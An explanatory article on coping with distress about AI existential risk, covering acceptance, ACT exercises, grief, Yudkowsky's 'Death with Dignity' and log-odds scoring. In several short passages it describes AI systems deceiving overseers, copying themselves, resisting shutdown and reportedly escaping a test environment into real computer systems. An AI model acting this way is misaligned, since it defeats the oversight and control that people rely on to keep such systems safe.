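# Coping practices and psychological support for people distressed by AI risk

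## Who is distressed by AI risk, and what coping means

AI risk distress is fear, grief, despair or exhaustion that comes from believing advanced artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe. The feared catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for example if AI systems take control and people never regain it. Fear of losing one's job to AI is different, though many people have both. Since 2022 or earlier, essayists, activists, peer groups and a few specialist therapists have offered help specifically for this distress, and ordinary therapists now encounter it too. Very few trials have studied it, and most of the evidence comes from personal accounts, surveys and research on similar fears, such as distress about climate change.

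### Why some informed people expect a catastrophe

The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Engineers train AI systems on data rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and nobody yet has a reliable way to make a trained system pursue the aims its makers intended. Researchers call this the alignment problem. A very capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown, because it could achieve almost none of its aims once switched off. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) lists two further worries: that people will use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, and that AI will start improving AI faster than anyone can follow.

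The argument feels less remote than it did a few years ago because current systems carry out long tasks on their own, break into software, and speed up the research that produces their successors. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, each disclosed that models had escaped a testing environment and got into real computer systems without permission.

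P(doom) is a half-joking name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios collected several of these estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says it is above 10% within the next decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which includes outcomes short of extinction. The estimates therefore measure different things, and nobody derives them from past cases, because there are none. Researchers in a lab may use 10% as shorthand for "we are very uncertain", but to people outside it sounds like a warning of a one-in-ten chance of disaster from those responsible for safety.

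Timelines are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. They affect distress separately from p(doom). A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. The same risk spread from late 2026 to the start of 2030 is about 3% a year, and a child who is ten at the start of that period would still be in school at the end.

Many informed people reject these concerns. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) complains that believers rarely describe a concrete route to extinction, that they rely on runaway self-improvement nobody has observed, and that AI companies profit from sounding dangerous. He cites a report by the research institute RAND, which could not show in any of its scenarios that AI would definitely create an extinction threat, but could not rule one out either. The demand for a concrete route seems fair. The objection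 about self-improvement is weaker than it was, given how much AI now contributes to AI research, although faster research is still some way from a runaway process. This disagreement matters for anyone offering help. A therapist can tell a client who fears lifts that lifts are safe, but nobody is in a position to tell a client that superintelligence is safe, or to confirm that it will kill everyone.

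### Three groups who look for help

For people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent these outcomes, thinking about the threat is part of the job. The clearest sign that some of them struggle is the advice they write for each other. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) compiled dozens of essays and resources for the field and was expanded a year later. The list includes a warning from Anna Salamon, a long-standing member of that community, that AI is mostly not the sort of emergency in which burning oneself out helps. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrasing for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He then told the BBC that AI staff are frightened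 (The News International, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, 2026). This is one man's account of his colleagues, given in the week he left in protest, and it doesn't show how many of them feel that way.

A larger group does not work on AI risk but follows the debate on X or on forums such as LessWrong, where much of it has taken place. They may know the arguments as well as the professionals do, but they have no job through which to act on them. Much of the writing about coping came from this group in the spring of 2022, after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, published an essay on "death with dignity". Some who post about their fear describe nightmares and rumination, and some say that thoughts that once reassured them stopped helping as the models improved.

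Another group is members of the public who had hardly thought about AI risk until they saw it in the news, and September 2026 is the best example so far. On 8 September Coxon, who was 27 and had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the developers themselves sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger publicly agreed. Axios described "an online panic" as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Zeteo recounted that by the next evening Coxon was on CNN and Hinton was on the BBC's *Newsnight* calling 10% a reasonable estimate. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that the post passed 150 million views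 and that Coxon had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which makes it hard to read his own warning as marketing.

To explain why this warning spread when earlier ones had not, Fortune (2026) pointed to the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer, which had given people a tangible case of AI going wrong. By the end of the month, public radio had broadcast Hale and Raney's *AI has sparked anxiety* (2026), a segment on managing such fears. By early October, therapists were reporting more clients anxious about AI, according to Coleman's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026).

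Many people are concerned about AI risk, but no one has a good count of how many are distressed by it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of American adults said they were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% said they were somewhat concerned. People can tell a pollster they are concerned without being distressed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken some three months before Coxon's post, in which 27% thought extinction from AI likely but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves roughly 2% who did both. Ranking political issues is also a poor measure of distress, because a person can lie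 awake over AI and still vote on the price of food. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that believing in the risk and being distressed by it are separate things.

### What psychologists mean by coping

Coping is whatever people think, feel or do in response to stress, whether on purpose or by habit. The best-known division comes from the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who in 1984 separated problem-focused coping, "managing or altering the problem causing the distress", from emotion-focused coping, "regulating emotional responses to the problem". *The Coping Circumplex Model* (Stanisławski, 2019) quotes both definitions and reviews their later history. A software engineer uses problem-focused coping when she changes jobs to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and emotion-focused coping when she stops reading AI news after nine in the evening and rings a friend instead.

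Folkman later added a third kind, meaning-focused coping, for strains that go on for years and that the sufferer cannot remove. *Identifying Types of Eco-Anxiety, Eco-Guilt, Eco-Grief, and Eco-Coping in a Climate-Sensitive Population* explains that people coping this way draw on their beliefs, values and existential goals to keep themselves going. The idea came partly from evidence that people under chronic stress have useful positive emotions as well as distress, which Folkman and Judith Moskowitz reviewed in *Stress, Positive Emotion, and Coping*. For example, a father who fears that AI will cut his daughter's life short might still coach her football team because he thinks being a good father is worth it however long they have. He hasn't reduced the risk or talked himself out of believing in it. His continued belief matters because, in the research on children and climate change that *Eco-anxiety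 in children* summarises, meaning-focused coping goes with acknowledging the problem, while denial and distraction count as emotion-focused.

The distinction between problem-focused and emotion-focused coping is useful, but the categories are imprecise. Lazarus came to think it had encouraged "an oversimple conception of the way coping works". Making a plan, for example, both guides action and calms the planner, so it belongs in both categories. Emotion-focused coping is the less coherent of the two. The COPE, a widely used questionnaire, includes both acceptance and denial in it, though these are close to opposites for someone frightened of AI. The labels describe the aim of a coping effort, not whether it works, which may depend on how much control the person has. *Identifying Types of Eco-Anxiety* warns that relying on problem-focused coping alone can add to distress when a threat is hard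 to control, as climate change is. *A wise person plants a tree* limits this warning to people acting individually and is more hopeful about collective action. The wider evidence is mixed. Stanisławski cites studies of uncontrollable situations in which problem-focused coping was associated with more distress, and others in which it was associated with less.

Therapies draw on all three kinds. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), probably the most widely studied, assumes that thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, so changing one can change the rest. The therapist and client identify a specific thought, examine the evidence for and against it, and look for a more accurate version. They also change behaviour, for example by having the client check the news less and see whether the feared result follows. The thought "AI might kill us all" may still seem accurate after this examination,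 but related thoughts often won't. One such thought, "There is no point seeing my friends until this is solved", is partly a prediction about seeing friends, which the client can test within days.

### Four things "helping" could mean

Saying that a practice helped someone could mean that the person feels less distressed, functions better (sleeping, working, looking after their children), has more accurate beliefs, or does more to help address the risk. These changes often occur together, but one can happen without the others.

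Suppose a teacher hears Coxon's warning on the news, stops sleeping and starts missing work. A friend assures her that AI is all hype, and she sleeps again and returns to her classes. Her distress and functioning have both improved, but she hasn't examined any arguments, so if her friend is right, she was lucky. She also abandons the letter she had planned to write to her representative. If she had instead joined a campaign and read about AI every night, she might have become better informed and more useful but slept worse. Research on climate change suggests a similar trade-off. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* cites the psychologist Maria Ojala's finding that young people who did more problem-focused coping also had more negative feelings, though less so if they combined it with meaning-focused coping. This is a correlation,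 so perhaps being more worried leads people to act more.

Helpers weigh the four differently. Clinicians mostly look at distress and functioning, while writers in the AI safety community tend to insist on accuracy. Scammell and DivineMango, for example, begin their list with a caution from the LessWrong author Ruby that whatever strategy people find should keep them in touch with reality, even if it is uncomfortable. Accuracy is hard to assess because nobody can tell today whether a p(doom) is right, so one can only ask how the person arrived at it.

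Researchers also take a side on this, sometimes without meaning to, when they choose a questionnaire. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, a pilot trial on schoolchildren's distress about climate change, the primary outcome was coping. One item that counts towards meaning-focused coping reads "I have faith in humanity; we can fix climate change". If the item were about AI instead, a person who thinks humanity's odds are poor would get a lower score for meaning-focused coping by answering honestly.

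### What each kind of evidence can show

A testimonial is one person's account of what happened to them. It can show that a practice is bearable, suggest how it might work, and sometimes reveal a harm nobody had thought to ask about. But readers can't tell from it what would have happened without the practice, and people rarely write about practices that failed them.

Surveys can estimate how common something is and what it correlates with, if the people who answer resemble those who don't. If a survey shows that members of a peer group are calmer than non-members, the group may have calmed them, or calmer people may be more likely to stay.

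An uncontrolled before-and-after study measures the same people before and after they receive help, so it can show that they changed but not that the help caused the change. People look for help when they feel worst, and most periods of distress ease on their own. Someone who joined a support group in the week of Coxon's post would probably have felt better by November without it.

A controlled trial deals with this by also following similar people who received no help or a different kind. Ideally, participants are assigned at random, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. The choice of comparison still matters, because a therapy is more likely to outperform a waiting list than the same number of hours with a sympathetic listener. Participants in therapy trials also generally know which group they are in.

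An effect size expresses how big a difference is in a form that allows comparison across questionnaires. The usual one divides the gap between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{average distress without the help} - \text{average distress with it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

In an invented example, two groups both start at 14 on an anxiety scale with a standard deviation of 5. After eight weeks, the treated group averages 8 and the untreated group 10.5. The effect size is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, which is conventionally called "medium". If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person is now less anxious than about 69% of the untreated group. A before-and-after study of the treated group alone would have shown a drop of 6 points and an effect size of 1.2, more than twice as large, because it would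 have included improvement that would have happened without treatment. With 20 people in each group, an observed effect size of 0.5 is compatible with anything from very slight harm to a benefit of about 1.1.

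## Acceptance, and how it differs from resignation

Acceptance means no longer struggling inwardly against a fact or feeling, while staying free to act on it. Many people hear the word as advice to give up, so anyone who recommends it for distress about AI risk has to explain the difference. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, did so in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling global problems. He imagined a patient with an illness that will probably kill her within a year whatever she does, but which she might survive if she does everything right. One healthy attitude, he suggested, is to accept fully that she may die and still take every step that improves her odds.

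A patient in denial tells herself that everything will work out, and she may neglect her treatment. Greenberg thinks the thought of dying would also keep coming back, so she would have to keep fighting it off. A resigned patient treats a probable death as certain and cancels appointments that might have saved her. An accepting patient can believe the odds are just as bad and still go to her appointments. Greenberg says plainly that he doesn't mean approval, so she can accept that she may die and still think it would be a disaster.

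Greenberg describes the inner change as moving a baseline of expectations to fit reality. A man who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scammer hates seeing his $7,000 balance, while a man who had $4,000 and received a $3,000 windfall is delighted by the same balance. The first man will feel better once he stops comparing his balance with $10,000. The analogy is imperfect for AI risk, because his loss has already happened. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance has lost only her confidence in the future. An accurate baseline for her is "we will probably survive, and we may not", and moving it to "we are going to die" would be going too far.

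The LessWrong author Ruby admits to feeling that pull in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). He writes that certain doom can be easier to live with than uncertainty, and that bad news might hurt less if he held out no hope. He tries to resist the pull, although he guesses the chance of things going well is only about 3% to 5%.

Ruby also differs from Greenberg on what to accept, though mostly in wording. Greenberg talks about accepting reality, but also wants to change it. Ruby says he doesn't accept reality, which he wants to change, and accepts only his emotional experience, meaning that he can tolerate it and needn't devote everything to escaping it. It is still useful to distinguish facts from feelings, because a person can accept one without the other. For example, a researcher may discuss extinction calmly all day and drink every evening to avoid feeling anything about it.

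### Making room for the feeling

Ruby first offered advice in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, which he published in April 2022, after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay and a run of striking results from AI labs had alarmed many LessWrong readers within two weeks. He asked people to work out their own expectations before adopting anyone else's panic, and to find their own way of living with the conclusion. He told them to be gentle with themselves, since coming to terms with it might take months. He also advised them to do nothing rash, to be patient if they couldn't contribute yet, and to beware the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when many people could each take the same risky step, the one who most overrates it is likely to take it on everyone's behalf.

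Ruby's argument for patience is now somewhat dated. It rested partly on the fact that even people with the shortest timelines expected years, not weeks, and timelines have since shortened. His first piece of advice was also hard for some readers to act on. A layperson who had long followed the debate replied that people on the forum seemed to be predicting everyone's death, and that laypeople had no way to check whether they were right.

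The first of the *Slow Guide*'s two steps is to let unpleasant feelings be there. Ruby calls fighting them "Struggling" and making space for them "Acceptance". He relies on the claims that people can tolerate almost all emotions and can have several at once. Someone who dreads the next decade can therefore enjoy dinner while still feeling the dread. Ruby reports that the dread is more likely to recede for a while when he stops fighting it. By 2025 he had been a father for a year, and wrote that he didn't know whether his daughter would get an adolescence. He still stood by the advice but no longer thought it a full answer to expecting the death of everyone he valued.

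The second step is to pursue whatever value remains. He asks whether you would burn your last $1,000 if a fire had already burned the other $999,000 of your million. For him, the remaining value includes meals, music and time with his child as well as work on the problem, because he thinks people need some good things now to function.

Ruby says people may change a feeling by correcting a mistaken belief or changing the world, but not by adopting a comforting falsehood or filling their attention so completely that they might as well not believe in the risk. He allows gratitude journaling, which puts good things alongside the bad, but rules out drugs and addictive video games.

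This strictness has a downside. Ruby says he probably looks at doom too much, and it may hurt him a bit. One commenter thought it sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals for keeping a high p(doom) in mind for as many hours a day as possible. A diagnosis from a forum thread is weak evidence, but the danger is plausible, because someone can ruminate for hours and consider it honesty. For readers who can think of nothing but doom, Ruby recommends exposure and response prevention, a therapy in which people face what they dread without performing the ritual that usually relieves their fear.

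### Grieving a future

Gretta Duleba emphasises grief more. She was a therapist when she wrote *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023) and later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about AI. She starts from a nursery rhyme that says to look for a remedy if an ailment has one, and otherwise to "never mind it". She argues that people should act on what they can control and accept what they can't. She thinks the great threats are mostly beyond people's control, and says that people who refuse to accept this tend to become anxious, angry or depressed.

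Separating what people can control from what they can't works better for actions than for problems. Nearly everyone lacks control over "AI risk" as a whole, and a reader who classifies it that way might conclude there is nothing to do. But she can entirely control whether she writes to her representative on Saturday, even though she can't control the reply.

Duleba asks people to grieve for what they can't control, so she doesn't really want them to "never mind" it. Most guides to grief deal with someone who has died. To grieve for a future, she first pictures in detail the one she had expected and what she loved about it, and reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. She then pictures the world she now believes in and notices the differences, a few of which may be a relief. Anger, fear and despair build up, and at their height she doubts that she can stand them, but they have always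 subsided. Afterwards she stretches, drinks some water, rests and gets on with her life. She repeats the process over time, and warns against both avoiding grief and living in it.

Duleba also asks readers to notice the present. Dread is mostly about the coming years, and a person can have good hours during bad months. In *For every ailment under the sun*, a speech for the non-religious winter gathering Secular Solstice, she describes grieving for her three children until the pain peaks and fades, then noticing that they are still alive.

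This doesn't work for everyone. One reader of the essay agreed with much of it and was "still not okay". He envied his wife, who had never heard of these beliefs, and decided he probably needed to leave LessWrong. Another reader thought grief was unnecessary because acceptance is a single move in which "you say all's well and you move on". That sounds closer to approval, though he said he would still try to stop a catastrophe if he could. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, credits his composure to a distaste for drama. He considers going mad as the world ends a cliché and declines to act it out. He doubts that his methods will help many other people. People who try Duleba's exercise and feel nothing, or feel worse each time, have no reason to think they are failing at acceptance.

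### Ordinary life under the bomb

To help people worried about AI, a LessWrong member posted *On Living in an Atomic Age* (Lewis, 1948), an essay about living with the threat of the atomic bomb. Lewis told his readers that they and everyone they loved were "already sentenced to death before the atomic bomb was invented", and that the bomb had added one more way to die early to a world that already had many. If a bomb came, he wanted people to be working, bathing their children and playing darts with friends, "not huddled together like frightened sheep". He wrote that bombs might break people's bodies but "need not dominate our minds".

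The advice about how to spend an evening is good, but the argument for it covers only a person's own death. C. S. Lewis himself raised the objection that the bomb might end civilisation for ever. He answered that science already expects the universe to run down and all life to vanish, so the real question is whether anything exists beyond nature, and he argued that something does. A reader without his Christian faith has only the claim that extinction soon is much like extinction in billions of years. A commenter on the post objected that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner is a considerable difference, which seems right.

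Lewis's picture also shows how hard it is to recognise acceptance from outside. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, looked around London in the month of Coxon's warning, saw people reading books, and took it as a sign that they were acting as if the threat weren't there. Some may have been in denial. Others may have thought hard about AI and decided to read anyway, and many probably didn't believe in the risk.

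### How ACT turns acceptance into exercises

Ruby calls his approach his own version of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) and related therapies. The psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues developed ACT from the 1980s onwards. A CBT therapist would test a frightening thought, but an ACT therapist focuses more on what the client does while having it, so ACT still applies when testing doesn't disprove the thought.

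A mother reading to her six-year-old at bedtime might think, "My daughter will not grow up." Usually she stops reading and checks the AI news on her phone.

First the mother notices the thought as a thought by telling herself, "I'm having the thought that my daughter will not grow up." Therapists call this defusion. Some ask clients to imagine their thoughts drifting past like leaves on a stream. She doesn't have to decide whether the thought is true, though the new wording makes it easier to see that it is a prediction.

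Then she makes room for the feeling by letting her chest stay tight for a few breaths instead of trying to relax it.

Next she names a value. In ACT, a value is a direction, such as being an attentive parent, rather than a goal that someone can complete or fail. "Seeing my daughter reach 18" is a goal, and AI could prevent it, but she can be attentive tonight whatever happens later.

Finally, she acts on the value by finishing the chapter. If she also values protecting her daughter, she might set aside an hour on Saturday to write to her representative.

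The thought will probably come back tomorrow, and that isn't a failure. The exercise is meant to stop the thought from ending the story. Clients often go wrong by using it to get rid of the thought, which continues their old struggle. One commenter on the *Slow Guide* uses a simpler version, listing job, family and doom as things that matter, in that order, and refusing to let doom take over the list. The commenter finds that this helps every day. Researchers have tested ACT on other fears, but for AI risk distress the evidence is still personal accounts like this one.

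### Two hard cases

Lewis's reminder that we were always going to die may console a man of sixty, but it offers little to parents of young children. A mother who fears that her daughter will die at eight isn't consoled to hear that the girl was always going to die at some age. Lowering her expectations may also feel like a betrayal, as if she had stopped fighting for the child. The example of Greenberg's patient is some help because it separates expectation from effort. The mother can admit that her daughter may not grow up and still fight just as hard for her.

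Her p(doom) matters a great deal, though. A commenter told Ruby that the *Slow Guide* would be very different for someone at 20% or 50%. The same is true of Duleba's way of grieving, which involves picturing the new future as the real one. If the mother puts the risk at 10%, she thinks AI very probably won't prevent her daughter from growing up. Mourning the girl's whole adulthood every week would train the mother to expect something she doesn't believe will happen. She could instead grieve for the security she used to feel and keep making ordinary plans, such as dentist's appointments.

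Other people fear mass suffering more than death, for example a future in which AI systems keep people or other minds in misery. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, named extraordinary suffering alongside extinction when she introduced Greenberg. Most traditional consolations don't help with this fear. Greenberg passed on two old arguments against fearing death, that nobody minded not existing before they were born and that the dead aren't there to be harmed, but both assume that the feared future contains no experience. The word "acceptance" can also sound obscene when applied to torture, so anyone using it has to say explicitly that it doesn't mean approval.

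A person can still accept the feeling of fear. Ruby's claim that almost every emotion is tolerable is about the fear someone has now, so it can be true even if the future they imagine would be unbearable. They can recognize that a frightening image is only an image, let the horror rise and fall, and return to what they were doing. But someone who fears suffering more than death may begin to think of dying as a way out. They then need a crisis line or a clinician the same day, and shouldn't try to manage with acceptance exercises alone.

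### Does acceptance make people passive?

The main objection to acceptance can be set out as an argument:

1. People act against a threat because it frightens them.
2. Acceptance makes them less frightened.
3. Nothing else will move them as strongly.
4. So people who accept AI risk will do less to prevent it.

The first premise is partly true, since fear does motivate people, but too much of it hinders them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, summarises a survey by Greenberg's team of about 80 people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. About 52% said that psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Those difficulties included imposter syndrome and trouble switching off, so fear wasn't always the cause. The respondents had also already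 chosen this work, so their answers are weak evidence about people who would never have started without being frightened.

The second premise misdescribes the aim of acceptance, because neither ACT nor the *Slow Guide* is meant to remove the fear. But many people, including Ruby, do find acceptance calming, so the premise is often true in practice.

The third premise is the weakest. People also act out of love, duty or anger, and acceptance leaves all of these in place. Ruby keeps working because he thinks a good person would, and judges himself by whether he tries. In *Existential Risk*, the investor Albert Wenger accepts that the climate will get a lot worse before it gets better, and meanwhile he funds research, invests in energy start-ups and stays politically active. One energetic man's example can't show how acceptance affects most people, but it does show that acceptance and action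 can go together.

The objection is more persuasive against some of the advice that often accompanies acceptance. Duleba, for example, gives readers permission to find meaning in work unrelated to the great threats. That is humane advice for a nurse with no particular influence over AI, and it probably does no harm to the world. But it might dissuade a capable engineer who was about to move into safety research, and nobody has measured how often that happens. The last step of the ACT exercise is a practical safeguard. Someone who says she has accepted the risk, and believes she could do something useful about it, should be able to name what she will do next and when.

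## Reasons to keep working when success looks unlikely

A person can accept the danger and her fear of it and still wonder why she should work on the problem. If humanity will almost certainly lose, her efforts seem to change nothing. Writers who have tried to answer this mostly agree that people should keep improving the odds and stay honest about them. They disagree about what people should hope for and take pride in as they work.

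### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". His premise was that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. He imagined a researcher who finds hints that a new AI system is planning to deceive its operators. Her managers ask what they can do, and nobody knows. They carry on because the hints might be wrong and rivals are close behind. Yudkowsky thought that if the more careful companies stopped, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

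He saw that this belief makes it hard to keep going, since "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". So he suggested that people stop letting their feelings depend on whether humanity survives, and try to help it die with slightly more dignity. An action earns dignity if it improves humanity's odds, even if everyone dies anyway. For example, he thought it more dignified to die after someone had clearly warned the managers than to die because nobody had tried to build a tool that could warn them.

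The date confused many readers, and the essay's last answer says it was an April Fool's joke. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and that answer were jokes. The zeros were a loose way of saying "very low". Not everyone at MIRI shared his view. In a survey the year before, five of its researchers gave estimates of the danger ranging from 66% to 98%. MIRI hadn't given up. In 2024 it set out its actual strategy, in which policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

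Yudkowsky's idea of "dignity" includes continuing to fight. When an imagined reader asks whether he should accept certain death and stop fighting, Yudkowsky replies, "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up wouldn't improve anyone's odds. He does allow people to rest. He writes that he worked hardest when he put humanity's chances nearer 50%, partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. He also tells people not to run through the streets wailing, but says they may have a breakdown in private or with a trusted friend.

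Much of the essay warns against assuming something comforting on the grounds that all is lost otherwise. Suppose a researcher has a plan that works only if the leading companies agree to share their safety research. She thinks this unlikely, but reasons that everyone will die otherwise, so she may as well assume the companies will agree. Yudkowsky objects that people rarely stop at one such assumption. If she makes five, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 1 in 3,000. Meanwhile, she is neglecting work that would help in the far more likely case that at least one is false. Yudkowsky grants that good surprises happen, but expects them to benefit people who have kept preparing for reality, because the surprise probably won't be the one a particular person was counting on.

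*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary on LessWrong, explains why Yudkowsky would have discouraged people change their goal rather than their belief that success is unlikely. People who think they can't succeed often do nothing, even when some actions would still help. Deciding that success is likely could cheer them up, but beliefs are connected, so one false belief soon distorts others. Changing the goal from "humanity survives" to "my actions improve humanity's odds" doesn't require them to believe anything false. This seems right, but improvements in the odds can't be observed the way survival can, so people may credit themselves for work that did nothing.

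### Counting in log odds

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{log odds} = \log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a base-2 logarithm, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. All four improvements below are worth about one bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds of survival | Gain in log odds | Gain in probability |
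|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1:999 to 1:499 | 1.00 bit | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 1:49 | 1.01 bits | 1 percentage point |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1.00 bit | 16.7 percentage points |
| 90% to 94.7% | 9:1 to 18:1 | 1.00 bit | 4.7 percentage points |

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 66.7% adds about 167 times as much probability as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, but both earn the same dignity because each roughly doubles the odds. This scoring appeals to people who think survival is very unlikely, because their work can earn a noticeable score even if it adds little probability.

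She arguably doesn't need log odds. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% looks like "from 0% to 0%" only because of rounding. With about 8 billion people alive, the extra 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives on average, far more than most people could hope to save in any other way. But 0.2% feels much like 0.1%, and log odds help make the difference feel real.

A commenter on the essay objected that log odds are the wrong thing to maximise. Suppose plan A will leave humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability, while plan B guarantees a 0.5% chance. Plan A gives a 0.55% chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose it. But the average of plan A's two log odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%, so anyone maximising average log odds would choose plan B.

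The same flaw means the score can reward people for avoiding information, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky wants. A person who starts at 0.55%, and could find out whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%, would lose 0.8 bits on average just by finding out.

The reply on LessWrong was that log odds are only a short-term guide for when the odds are very low, and that the long-term goal is still the plain probability of survival. It gave the analogy of a bet with a 51% chance of doubling your money and a 49% chance of losing it all. The bet is favourable on average, but if you stake everything on it ten times in a row, you have about a 0.1% chance of ending with any money. Someone who expects to bet many times should stake a fraction each time and let the gains multiply.

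Work on AI risk could be similar if survival needs many improvements, each building on the last. Starting from 0.1%, five bits raise the chance of survival to only 3.1%, but another five raise it to 50.6%. The early bits matter because they put the later ones within reach. The commenter was only partly satisfied, and replied that anyone who expects the later bits should say that humanity's chances are already much better than 0.1%. That seems right to me about what to believe, but the early work is still valuable if the later bits are merely possible.

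Plain probability is therefore the better measure for choosing between projects. Log odds are more useful for morale, though even then nobody can measure how many bits an effort adds. Yudkowsky himself now gives little credit for partial measures. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes him calling anything short of a global shutdown of advanced AI development "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". This fits his definition only if he thinks that measures such as testing models for dangerous abilities barely change the odds. Someone who tests models for a living probably disagrees, and would be unwise to judge her work by his estimate.

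### Doing one's best

Duncan Sabien, in *A Way To Be Okay* (2023), bases self-respect on effort. When Sabien looked after middle-school children who were struggling with parents or friends, he often told them not to put their "victory conditions" inside someone else's head. A girl who can't feel settled until her parents admit they were unfair may wait forever. She could instead define victory as calmly telling them what she thought.

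Sabien's theory is that people feel all right only while they have a plan and expect it to work. Many people's plans depend on being alive in thirty years. If AI risk makes them stop expecting that, the theory predicts that they will get depressed, search frantically for another plan or deceive themselves. Sabien's own plan is to do the best he can with what he has. That plan can succeed even if a catastrophe kills him. He thought it frighteningly likely that he would die before his child's twelfth birthday, yet he described himself as okay and able to enjoy his life.

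Sabien calls this "a sort of Stoic mentality". The Stoic teacher Epictetus opens *The Handbook (Encheiridion) of Epictetus* by dividing the world into what is up to us, such as our opinions, desires and aversions, and what isn't, such as our bodies, property and reputations. He says people who confuse the two will lament and blame gods and men. Strict Stoics held that nothing outside a person's own character is truly good or bad, but Sabien doesn't go that far. He thinks the end of humanity would be an immense tragedy, and says only that it "can't quite cut at the core of you".

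Sabien's measure can give a different result from Yudkowsky's. Suppose a researcher spends five years on a method for reading AI systems' plans, and the method could never have worked. If she did her best, she has met Sabien's standard but earned none of Yudkowsky's bits. One LessWrong reader objected to this sort of consolation because what happens to us depends on our results, however hard we try. That is true, and it is a good reason for her to keep checking whether her work is useful, but not to despise herself if it isn't.

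People prone to guilt may find "the best I could" a harsh standard, because they can always imagine having done one more hour. Sabien answers that many such hours are "fabricated options", choices that were never available. If a volunteer was too exhausted to work on Sunday, she didn't fail by resting. But she may not be sure she was too exhausted to work, and could spend the evening arguing with herself about it. She might do better to set a modest target in advance, such as four hours a week, and count the week a success if she meets it.

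In a postscript, Sabien suggests that his method may depend on his temperament. When he can't live by a value in one way, he looks for another. A father who wants his daughter to grow up can't swap that wish for a different one, so knowing that he did his best may relieve little of his grief.

Sabien also argues that good things still count after they end, a reason to work that log odds leave out. Girls in Afghanistan went to school during nearly two decades of American occupation, and they had those years even though the Taliban returned. By the same reasoning, delaying an AI catastrophe by one year would give about 8 billion people another year of life, even if nobody survived in the end.

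### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, replied to Yudkowsky's essay within days in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He took the phrase "play to your outs" from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. Suppose a player will lose within two turns, and two of the 20 cards left in her deck could save her, but only if she attacks now and leaves herself undefended. A good player attacks, because defending would only delay the loss, while attacking gives her a 10% chance of drawing one of those cards next turn and winning. She knows she will probably lose, but she plays as though she will draw one because she can't win any other way.

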